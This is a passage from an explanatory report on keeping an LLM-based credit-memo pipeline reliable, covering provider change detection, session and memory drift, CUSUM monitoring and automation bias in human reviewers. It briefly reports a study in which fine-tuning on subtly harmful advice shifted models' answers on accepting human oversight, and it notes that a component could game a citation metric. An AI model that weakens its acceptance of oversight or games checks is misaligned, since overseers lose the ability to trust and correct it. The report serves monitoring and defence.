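| Samples of text (Model Equality Testing) | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log probabilities (0.864 to 0.958) and the question set (0.802 to 0.944) overlap heavily, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish which is better at detecting changes. The difference in cost is clear, but $0.14 a year pays for only one response an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. Collecting ten an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is still very little.

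#### Changes at ten providers

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Combined years of tracking | Changes per year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
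| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has a 58 percent chance of changing at least once within a year (1 − e^−0.86). The differences between providers are less certain. OpenAI's count of zero changes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year, and DeepSeek's single endpoint was observed too briefly to support any conclusion. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable.

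No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

#### When the API gives no probabilities

Only 23 percent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that needs only the text a model returns.

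It relies on prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied. Temperature, *T*, is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of the next token. If only two tokens are in contention and the model's score for one exceeds its score for the other by *g*, the probability of the leading token is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the scores are tied, *g* is 0 and each token appears half the time. At a temperature of 0.001, a shift of 0.01 in *g* raises one token's probability from 50 to 99.995 percent. The same shift would have no visible effect on a prompt where one token is already well ahead.

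To detect a change in a model, a program first sends it many short prompts, three times each at the lowest temperature, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each and records the answers as a reference. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each and compares the mix of answers with the reference.

In a laboratory test with nine models, this method reached a detection quality of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. The program found suitable prompts for 73 to 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how thoroughly it searched.

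Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. The notice confirms that detection, although a new model is easier to detect than a small update.

### Measuring how much an unchanged model differs from itself

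Each of these tests needs a baseline for normal variation. Kaplan's method, from October 2026, first establishes one by comparing two samples from the same model, where any measured difference is noise. It then applies the test to models altered by known amounts. When it finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Another model classified the fine-tuned models' answers to questions on topics such as accepting human oversight. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the tested model's answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better classifier would.

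The change was concentrated in certain kinds of behaviour, so an overall score would have missed it. One model could reason before answering. Its behaviour barely changed with reasoning on until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful, but shifted steadily with reasoning off as the harmful share rose. A desk that tests a model with full reasoning but shortens the reasoning for routine memos could miss a change that affects those memos.

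Kaplan used only two small models and altered them deliberately, so the thresholds won't apply to a provider's updates. But the desk could easily copy the test of a model against itself by asking the model its 200 questions twice on the same day and recording how many outcomes differ.

### False alarms and delay

An hourly test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year, because it would run 8,760 times. Over the 42.8 combined years that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked, the same test would have raised about 3,750 false alarms, a hundred times the number of changes they reported.

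The desk could act only after several alarms in a row. If the test detects a change with probability *p* each hour, the average wait for *r* consecutive alarms is

(1 − pʳ) / (pʳ × (1 − p)) hours

| Alarms in a row | False alarms per year | Average wait, obvious change (p = 0.8) | Average wait, slight change (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 1.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 14 hours |
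| 3 | About 0.01 | 4.8 hours | 51 hours |

Requiring two alarms removes 99 percent of false alarms and delays detection of an obvious change by less than two hours. These figures assume that each test uses new responses. If hourly tests each use the last 24 responses, two consecutive tests share most of their data, so one odd batch can trigger both.

A higher threshold also reduces false alarms, but it misses smaller changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared each day's responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule makes sense for monitoring 189 endpoints with no way to confirm a change, but the 37 suspected changes they reported probably leave out many smaller ones.

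The method with tied prompts shows why some protection against false alarms is necessary. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time. A rule that raised an alarm whenever either token was missing from the samples for any of the five prompts would raise one in 76 percent of checks on an unchanged model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore averaged the differences over the prompts and counted a change only if the average stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four.

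That rule would miss a short fault. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic notice about a decline in the quality of Claude Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. At four memos per working day, the desk could have produced about ten memos in that time.

The desk's best compromise is to repeat the test immediately after an alarm instead of waiting for the next scheduled one. Fifty new single-token requests cost less than a cent and can resolve most false alarms within minutes. An intermittent fault is harder to confirm. When 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, 24 hourly requests have only an 18 percent chance of including a misrouted one, and averaging would dilute its effect. The checks on individual memos remain the main protection against such faults.

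### What an alarm should trigger

Once a repeat test confirms an alarm, the desk should first rule out a change of its own, such as new instructions or a different reasoning setting. If the cause lies with the provider, it should take three steps:

- Hold the version. If the provider still offers the earlier fixed version, the desk returns to it. Otherwise, it switches to a backup model that has passed the same tests, or holds new memos until an analyst has checked them.
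- Re-run the planted-error test, with the changed model in place, and compare the results for each type of error with the previous ones.
- Review every memo since the last clean test, starting with the figures and conditions that determined the risk grade. This requires a log of the model name, settings and time of each request.

A confirmed alarm doesn't mean that the memos have become worse. In one change at Chutes, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. A new version may also be better. If the planted-error test shows no decline, the desk can accept the new version and record a new baseline, since comparisons with the old baseline would keep raising alarms.

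The desk should run the same test on announced updates before adopting them. Chishti and colleagues propose that an organisation write down what a model must do, test each kind of risk separately, and block any update that fails a test. The desk might require a new extraction model to take at least 98 percent of figures from the right line and year, and a new synthesis model to keep every covenant in the table it receives.

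The separate limits matter because an average can hide a serious failure. With them, an update that corrects ten rounding errors but omits a covenant would fail. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) similarly argues that severe harms should have fixed limits that gains elsewhere cannot offset.

Chishti and colleagues tested their approach on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Code for databases and logins remained stable across versions, while tasks that required a strict output format varied more. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. They interpret this as a sign of a silent change, but with three to five runs per prompt, it could equally be ordinary variation. They also set their pass marks by intuition. The desk can set its own more carefully by first running the current model through the tests several times, then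 allowing an update to vary as much as the current model does.

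## Detecting that the analysis is getting worse

The desk's memos can get worse even if no model in the pipeline changes. The cause is then the material the models receive or the length of the session, and tests for a changed model would not detect it.

| Cause | Example at the desk | Does a new session help? |
|---|---|---|
| The world moves | The market page still relies on last year's pulp prices | No |
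| The document store ages | A lender tightens a covenant, but the bank's file holds only the old agreement | No |
| Memory accumulates | A note about one packaging company ends up in the memo on another | Only if someone clears the notes |
| People patch the instructions | After a complaint about length, an analyst limits the covenant section to two lines, and the third covenant disappears | No |
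| A session runs long | At page 300 of a loan file, the component overlooks a condition from page 12 | Yes |

Patched instructions are easy to overlook as a cause because each patch looks like an improvement, as Anthropic's word limit did until broader tests showed a decline. Many organisations would miss such a decline because, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few can reliably assess the quality of a live system's output beyond basic error rates and response times.

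### Decline within one session

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how agents' accuracy changes during a single task. Nine models completed 10,664 runs of four artificial tasks, such as updating several account balances through a series of transactions. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. In another task, the agent had to follow a chain in which each link revealed only the next one. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four links, but only 67 percent of the time with eight and 27 percent with 16.

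Part of the decline probably comes from old mistakes rather than new ones. If an agent gets a balance wrong at step 5, it will still be wrong at step 15, even if the agent handles that step correctly. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a first error.

Each doubling of a task's length cut the agents' odds of success by about 36 percent when they had their full history, and by about 50 percent when they had only a summary of the current state and the latest turns.

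The models were mostly small or old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also doubtful. They include a 42 percent success rate for eight steps, supposedly based on an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is only 2 percent.

Analysis can get worse during a session, which is another reason for the desk to start a new session for each memo. Supplying the verified table of figures at the start is safer than cutting a session's history halfway through the work.

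#### The Five-Layer Architecture

*Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (Jadad, 2025) reports a similar decline in long conversations about business decisions. As a session went on, the models accepted fewer corrections, wrote more fluently without better evidence, and moved too quickly towards a conclusion.

Jadad proposes five layers of protection. The person and the model monitor their own typical mistakes, look for ways those mistakes reinforce each other, and challenge each other's reasoning. They also check their collaboration for false agreement and consider the people the decision will affect. A session opens with a prompt of about 4,000 words, followed by a seven-step calibration. If the model keeps flattering or hedging after three corrections, the session ends and a handoff note goes to the next session.

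This proposal has very little evidence behind it. Jadad was the only human participant and also judged the results. He worked with seven models on three simulated investment cases between August and October 2025, and all his assessments were qualitative. He did not count errors, compare the method with ordinary use in a controlled test, or check any decision against a known outcome. He describes the work as hypothesis-generating and lists nine hypotheses for others to test, but he overstates his results when he calls the need for step-by-step calibration an empirical finding.

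The desk could try two of his ideas with little effort. It could split long deliberations into shorter sessions, which he found more stable, and agree in advance on the conditions for stopping.

### Decline over months

The most dramatic figure for longer-term decline comes from a simulation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that the task success rate of multi-agent systems falls from 87.3 to 50.6 percent, a relative fall of 42 percent. Rath simulated 847 workflows, 289 of them in financial analysis, rather than observing working agents, and the simulation's parameters determined which answers counted as correct. The result shows what would happen if agents drifted as the simulation assumes. The reported p-values below 0.001 add no evidence, since almost any simulated difference becomes significant with enough runs.

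Rath measures drift with an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures in four groups:

Index = 0.30 × consistency of responses + 0.25 × stability of tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

Each group has a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Part of Rath's comparison is circular, because the index includes agreement between agents and the rate of human intervention. Systems with a low index will therefore tend to have more conflicts and interventions.

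The index can also fall when the analysis improves, because it measures change of any kind. If the desk's extraction component stopped reading the wrong column, its outputs would differ from the baseline and could lower the index.

#### Accumulated memory

There is evidence from real models for one of the causes. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep a memory between sessions, using ten memory systems and six models. The agents went through 50 to 200 sessions of generated conversation and answered questions with known answers along the way. The table gives results at session 50 for agents running on GPT-6 Luna.

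| How the memory works | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Revised facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the stored conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Keeps a running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Repeatedly consolidates its contents | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| The model manages its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

A memory that keeps everything loses no facts, but a search can return a similar entry or an old value instead of the right one. For example, it might return a covenant's original limit of 4.0 when a later amendment had lowered it to 3.5. A memory that rewrites itself tracks the latest value better but tends to lose facts that never changed. The model's own notes did well here, but the same method lost 76 percent of the facts with the older GPT-4o-mini.

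The decline was hard to see in the replies. Agents that searched stored conversations rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave someone else's value. Zhu and colleagues had asked for the value alone, which discourages an agent from admitting that it doesn't know. But when they replaced the questions with tasks that depended on a remembered fact, accuracy fell further, and most of the failed replies still looked complete. The desk should therefore test a component's memory by having it write part of a memo, because direct questions would overstate how well it remembers.

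In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), repeatedly rewriting a model's memory eventually cancelled its benefit. Every model's performance peaked well before step 400. By step 400, GLM 5.2 had fallen back to its no-memory level, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had fallen below its own. The results varied between memory systems, and one combination of system, model and task showed no decline.

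#### A record of one working agent

Records of real agents working over months are scarce. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a coding agent's eight months of work on one research project of 633,446 lines of code. At one point, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed in three sessions in a row, although the design documents were in its context each time.

From July 2026, Helwig logged the memory system's hooks, small programs that run automatically at moments such as the start of a session. The hooks failed 85 times in 78,933 runs, with 84 of the failures in the first three weeks and none in the last 20 days. The system became more reliable as Helwig and the agent fixed the causes, so decline over time is not inevitable.

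These numbers measure whether the memory software ran, not whether the agent's work was good. The record also covers only one project, with no comparison, and Helwig and the agent built and operated the system they report on. The closest earlier study Helwig found was qualitative and covered 391 sessions over one month. Nobody has yet shown whether a pipeline like the credit desk's gets worse, or how quickly.

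Helwig's system runs 11 automatic checks at the start of each session for problems such as an out-of-date search index. The desk could add a similar check that blocks new memos if the document store has not received its latest updates.

### Adding up small signs of decline

Suppose 4 percent of the desk's finished memos contain a material error, and the desk wants to detect a rise to 8 percent. One week's count is weak evidence of such a change. If the desk finishes 20 memos a week, two or more would be flawed in 19 percent of weeks at the old rate and in 48 percent of weeks at the new one.

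The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from many memos. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) recounts, and factories and hospitals now use it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends it for detecting subtle, gradual changes in medical AI.

The test asks how much more probable each result would be if the error rate were 8 percent instead of 4. A flawed memo would be twice as probable (0.08/0.04). A sound memo would be slightly less probable (0.92/0.96). Taking logarithms turns these ratios into weights that the desk can add:

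Flawed memo: log(0.08/0.04) = +0.693

Sound memo: log(0.92/0.96) = −0.043

After each memo, the desk adds its weight *w* to the running sum *S*, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

The desk investigates when the sum reaches 4. The results since the sum was last zero are then at least e⁴ (about 55) times as probable if the error rate is 8 percent as they are if it is 4 percent.

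*Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' performance, explains that the floor at zero stops past good results from hiding a new problem. Without the floor, a year at the old error rate would bring the sum to about −14. If the error rate then rose to 8 percent, the sum would take about 42 weeks just to get back to zero.

Here is how the sum might develop over nine weeks, assuming that it does not hit the floor partway through a week.

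| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed memos out of 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum at the end of the week | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 1.63 | 1.51 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 4.11 |

No week in the table is alarming by itself, but the sum passes 4 in the ninth.

#### Speed and false alarms

Once the error rate has risen to 8 percent, each memo adds an average of

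0.08 × 0.6931 − 0.92 × 0.0426 = 0.0163

The sum therefore takes roughly 4/0.0163, or 245, judged memos to reach 4, which is about 12 weeks at 20 memos a week. This estimate is slightly too high because it ignores the floor. A standard approximation that includes the floor gives an average of about 200 memos, or ten weeks, although the wait can be much shorter or longer.

The same approximation shows what a different alarm level would do.

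| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 460 memos (5 months) | 80 memos (4 weeks) |
| 3 | 1,600 memos (1.5 years) | 140 memos (7 weeks) |
| 4 | 4,800 memos (4.7 years) | 200 memos (10 weeks) |
| 5 | 13,800 memos (13 years) | 260 memos (13 weeks) |

Raising the alarm level by one point delays detection by about three weeks and cuts false alarms to roughly a third. A level of 3 may suit the desk better than 4 if an investigation takes an afternoon and a flawed memo can cost the bank millions.

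Crowder, in *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM*, calls this version of the test the quickest control chart for detecting small increases in the share of defective items. The test is still slow when the increase is very small. If the error rate rose only to 6 percent, the desk would need about 500 memos, or half a year, to detect the change. A rise to 20 percent would take about two weeks.

The desk has to choose the two error rates and the alarm level. In qicharts2's *bchart*, a free program that draws these charts, the default alarm level is 3.5 for a doubling of the odds, but according to the documentation, performance depends heavily on such choices. The baseline is especially important because if the true error rate had always been 6 percent, the desk would investigate about twice a year even though nothing had changed.

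#### Harder loans and imperfect reviewers

The sum can also rise because the desk starts handling harder loans. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, found the same problem in heart surgery, where a change in the mix of patients considerably affected the number of false alarms. *Debate* describes a version of the test that adjusts for the difficulty of each case. If *p* is a memo's expected chance of a material error and *R* is the increase in the odds that the desk wants to detect, the weights are

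Flawed memo: log(R / (1 − p + Rp))

Sound memo: log(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

With *R* at 2, a sound memo on a simple loan with a 2 percent chance of error subtracts 0.020. A sound memo on a complicated loan with a 10 percent chance subtracts 0.095, because getting a harder case right is better evidence that the pipeline is still working. The desk would need past reviews to estimate these chances, and a poor estimate would introduce errors.

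All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise every flawed memo. If they miss 30 percent, they observe a rise from 2.8 to 5.6 percent. With weights adjusted to those rates, the simple estimate of detection time increases from 245 memos to about 356.

### When nobody knows the outcome for years

Waiting instead to see which borrowers repay would delay detection. If it takes three years to find out whether a loan was sound, the desk will have written more than 3,000 further memos before the first evidence of a decline enters the sum.

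Repayment is also a poor test of a memo. A borrower may repay even though the memo missed a covenant, or default because of a recession that no analyst could have foreseen. Rejected loans have no repayment record. Repayment records are more useful for checking stated probabilities, such as whether about 5 percent of borrowers with a 5 percent predicted chance of default do default. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* proposes a CUSUM for this, but this check still requires waiting for the outcomes.

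Practitioners in other fields report the same difficulty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), draws on three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants said they lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, baselines for normal performance, and agreed thresholds for action. They also found it expensive to track a system over a long period.

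The report describes what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how common each difficulty is. Its quotations come from notes, because nobody recorded the workshops. Participants raised how often to monitor as an open question, and the report does not answer it.

#### Four substitutes for outcomes

The desk can observe several signs of quality within days or weeks, but each can look fine while the memos get worse, or look bad when the memos are no worse.

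| Substitute | How it can hide a decline | How it can suggest a decline that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Experts re-review a random sample | They overlook the same subtle errors as the checks | They become stricter |
| Recall on planted errors, measured monthly | Components make more errors, but the checks still catch the same share | Chance lowers the score on a small set |
| Share of broken citations | The cited page exists but doesn't support the claim | Someone moves or renumbers the files |
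| Disagreement between components | The components converge on the same mistake | One component improves before the others do |

Expert re-review is the closest substitute, because only it directly estimates how many finished memos are flawed. It is also the most expensive. If experts can review only five memos a week, the CUSUM will take 40 to 49 weeks to detect the rise from 4 to 8 percent. The memos have to be chosen at random, since reviewing only suspicious ones would exaggerate the error rate.

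The experts' standards may also change, as those of the people who voted on AI answers apparently did. The desk can check for this by mixing a few January memos, with the dates hidden, into each month's sample. If the experts start finding more errors in the January memos too, their standards have probably changed. The desk can also run a second CUSUM to detect sudden falls in the error rate, which may mean that the experts have become lenient.

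The share of planted errors that the checks catch, called recall, can stay the same while the memos get worse, because it doesn't measure how many errors the components that write the memos make. If the checks catch 70 percent of errors and the number of wrong claims rises from 20 to 40 a week, the number that get through rises from 6 to 12. Small monthly changes in recall also mean little. If the checks find 42 of 60 planted errors one month and 36 of a similar set the next, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

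Broken citations are the easiest signal to collect because a program can test every citation in every memo. But the test would not catch the problem with the $16 million EBITDA figure, which has a valid page reference, or a missing covenant, which has no reference to test. The workshop participants mentioned two relevant risks. The streetlight effect is the habit of looking where data are easiest to get, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. If the desk tells the synthesis component to avoid broken citations, the component may produce more citations that work but don't support the memo's claims.

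Agreement between components can be the most misleading signal. Suppose two components each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10 percent of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right (81 percent of the time) or both are wrong (1 percent), for a total of 82 percent. If both start to rely on the same faulty table, and are wrong together 20 percent of the time and right together otherwise, they agree on every question even though each makes twice as many errors as before. Rath's index counts agreement as a sign of stability, so the agreement part of the index would improve.

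The desk should therefore base its CUSUM on the expert sample and use the signals that are easier to collect to decide where to look next. A jump in broken citations could justify reviewing another ten memos that week, provided the desk keeps their results out of the random sample. The desk should also run a planted-error test as soon as new instructions take effect, instead of waiting for the monthly one.

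### Tracing a decline to its cause

One workshop participant complained of not knowing what to do after monitoring finds an anomaly. The CUSUM offers a starting point, because the date when the sum was last at zero is a rough estimate of when the decline began. The desk can compare that date with its log of new instructions, document updates and changes in the mix of loans.

The desk can rerun some of January's loan requests through the current pipeline, using the original documents, new sessions and empty memories. If the new memos are worse than January's, the instructions are the likely cause. If they are as good, the desk can restore the accumulated memories and run the same requests again. If the memos then get worse, that suggests the memories are the cause. If they are still good, the cause is probably newer documents, a changed market or harder loans.

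Zhu and colleagues' method can locate a memory problem more precisely. They asked an agent the same questions under three conditions: with its normal memory, with the right items from that memory placed in its context, and with the relevant passages from the original conversations. Suppose a component at the desk answers 60, 85 and 95 percent of questions correctly under those conditions. It loses 25 points by failing to retrieve what the memory holds, 10 because the memory lost facts or stored them badly, and the last 5 by misusing evidence in its context. The desk should repair the search first, since a more capable model can't use a covenant that the search never returns.

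## Human review and organisational responsibility

People handle the hardest cases under the safeguards described so far. Analysts clear the alarms, experts re-review a sample of finished memos, and the credit officer decides on the loan. This protects the bank only if they check the pipeline's output instead of approving it out of habit.

### What a person can add

A credit officer often knows things that aren't in any file. For example, the officer may know that the packaging manufacturer's finance director resigned last month, or that its largest customer is building its own plant. The officer can also ask the borrower for more documents or refuse the loan.

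People probably make different mistakes from language models. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, a second checker is most useful when it easily finds errors the first one misses. A lender who has read dozens of loan agreements expects a memo on an indebted company to discuss covenants, and may notice when it doesn't.

That advantage depends on the officer forming an independent view, which is harder after reading a fluent memo that opens with a recommendation. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It causes harm in two ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. An officer might not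 ask about covenants because no check flagged them, or might accept the debt ratio of 3.0 because it is in the memo.

Careful review is also hard to sustain when errors are rare. Suppose 4 percent of finished memos contain a material error and the officer notices 40 percent of those. At 20 memos a week, the officer would find a flawed memo about once every three weeks, and most of the checking would seem wasted. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of people judging AI output, points out how difficult it is to help judges when the AI is right most of the time but not always.

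### Trials with faulty advice

The best controlled evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in AI advice and score doctors' answers against a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

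Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the cases with flawed advice, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

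The trial does not show that the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm done by wrong advice, which misled some physicians, with the loss of correct advice that would have helped them. A third group with no AI advice would have separated these two effects.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that displayed possible diagnoses as they talked and some without AI. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. Their lists included the correct one in 74.6 percent of cases with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it.

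When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the first diagnosis of doctors who saw it matched it 55.8 percent of the time. But doctors who could not see the suggestion still made the same mistake 38.8 percent of the time. So more than two thirds of what looked like deference would have happened anyway, probably because the cases misled doctors and models alike. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, so the benefit they report warrants some caution.

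Other results vary with the people and the task. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported less trust in them on average. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement.

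Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
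|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The simulated product made so many errors that the results are a poor guide to how often radiologists go wrong in practice. The differences by experience are more useful, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such experiments, also reports that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. A bank that gives memo review to its newest analysts is therefore choosing the people most likely to accept a mistake. Seniority alone isn't enough, though, because even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

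### Whether stated reasons help

A memo that explains its conclusions seems easier to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice faults in a model's explanation. They recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw one example, which included a picture, a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning, which was either sound or contained one planted fault.

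| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A necessary step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants were much worse at detecting omissions than other faults. Their d′, the measure used earlier for AI checkers, was about 0.75 for omissions and 1.51 for contradictions. In 27.5 percent of the cases with a missing step, the participant missed the fault and also either agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system. The share was about half as large for contradictions and invented details.

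People who noticed a fault trusted the system much less (1.99 on average) than people who missed one (3.12). Those who missed the fault were about as trusting as people who had read sound reasoning.

People may detect fewer errors in ordinary reading than these rates suggest, because Park and colleagues asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Professionals may detect more, since the participants were online workers judging moral situations, with neither a credit officer's training nor a file of source documents. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention.

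They also varied how confidently the reasoning was worded. With hedged reasoning, 50.4 percent of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 40.5 percent for confident wording. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so confident wording may have made people less willing to object to anything, as well as worse at finding real faults. The AI checkers in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment were similarly lenient after an earlier repair. Either way, a synthesis component that writes every sentence with equal confidence makes the officer's job harder.

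When Park and colleagues gave the task to six AI models, the models showed the same weakness, catching 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions but only 30 to 68 percent of the omissions. The share of omissions caught rose from 31 percent with a general question about errors to 79 percent with a prompt that described the types of fault, while the rate of false alarms stayed at 20 percent. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the share to 90 percent but led to false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

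The desk therefore still needs its covenant rule. It should probably also give the officer a list of what to look for, although Park and colleagues tested such prompts only on models.

#### Evidence that explanations improve decisions

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from brief descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

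Part of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a plain answer. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. But when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit.

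Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations helped radiologists identify and correct the model's mistakes, but their figures on wrong advice offer little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent of the time with a plain answer. These rates come from only a few cases, but they suggest that the benefit of explanations came mainly from radiologists making better use of correct advice.

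A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, looked like the most balanced format but did worst in this respect. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who received the list chose it 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether its explanation was correct. Listing alternatives in a credit memo may therefore not make the officer more sceptical of the first option.

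#### Pointing the reader to doubtful cases

A warning about a particular case may work better than a longer explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average rating of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

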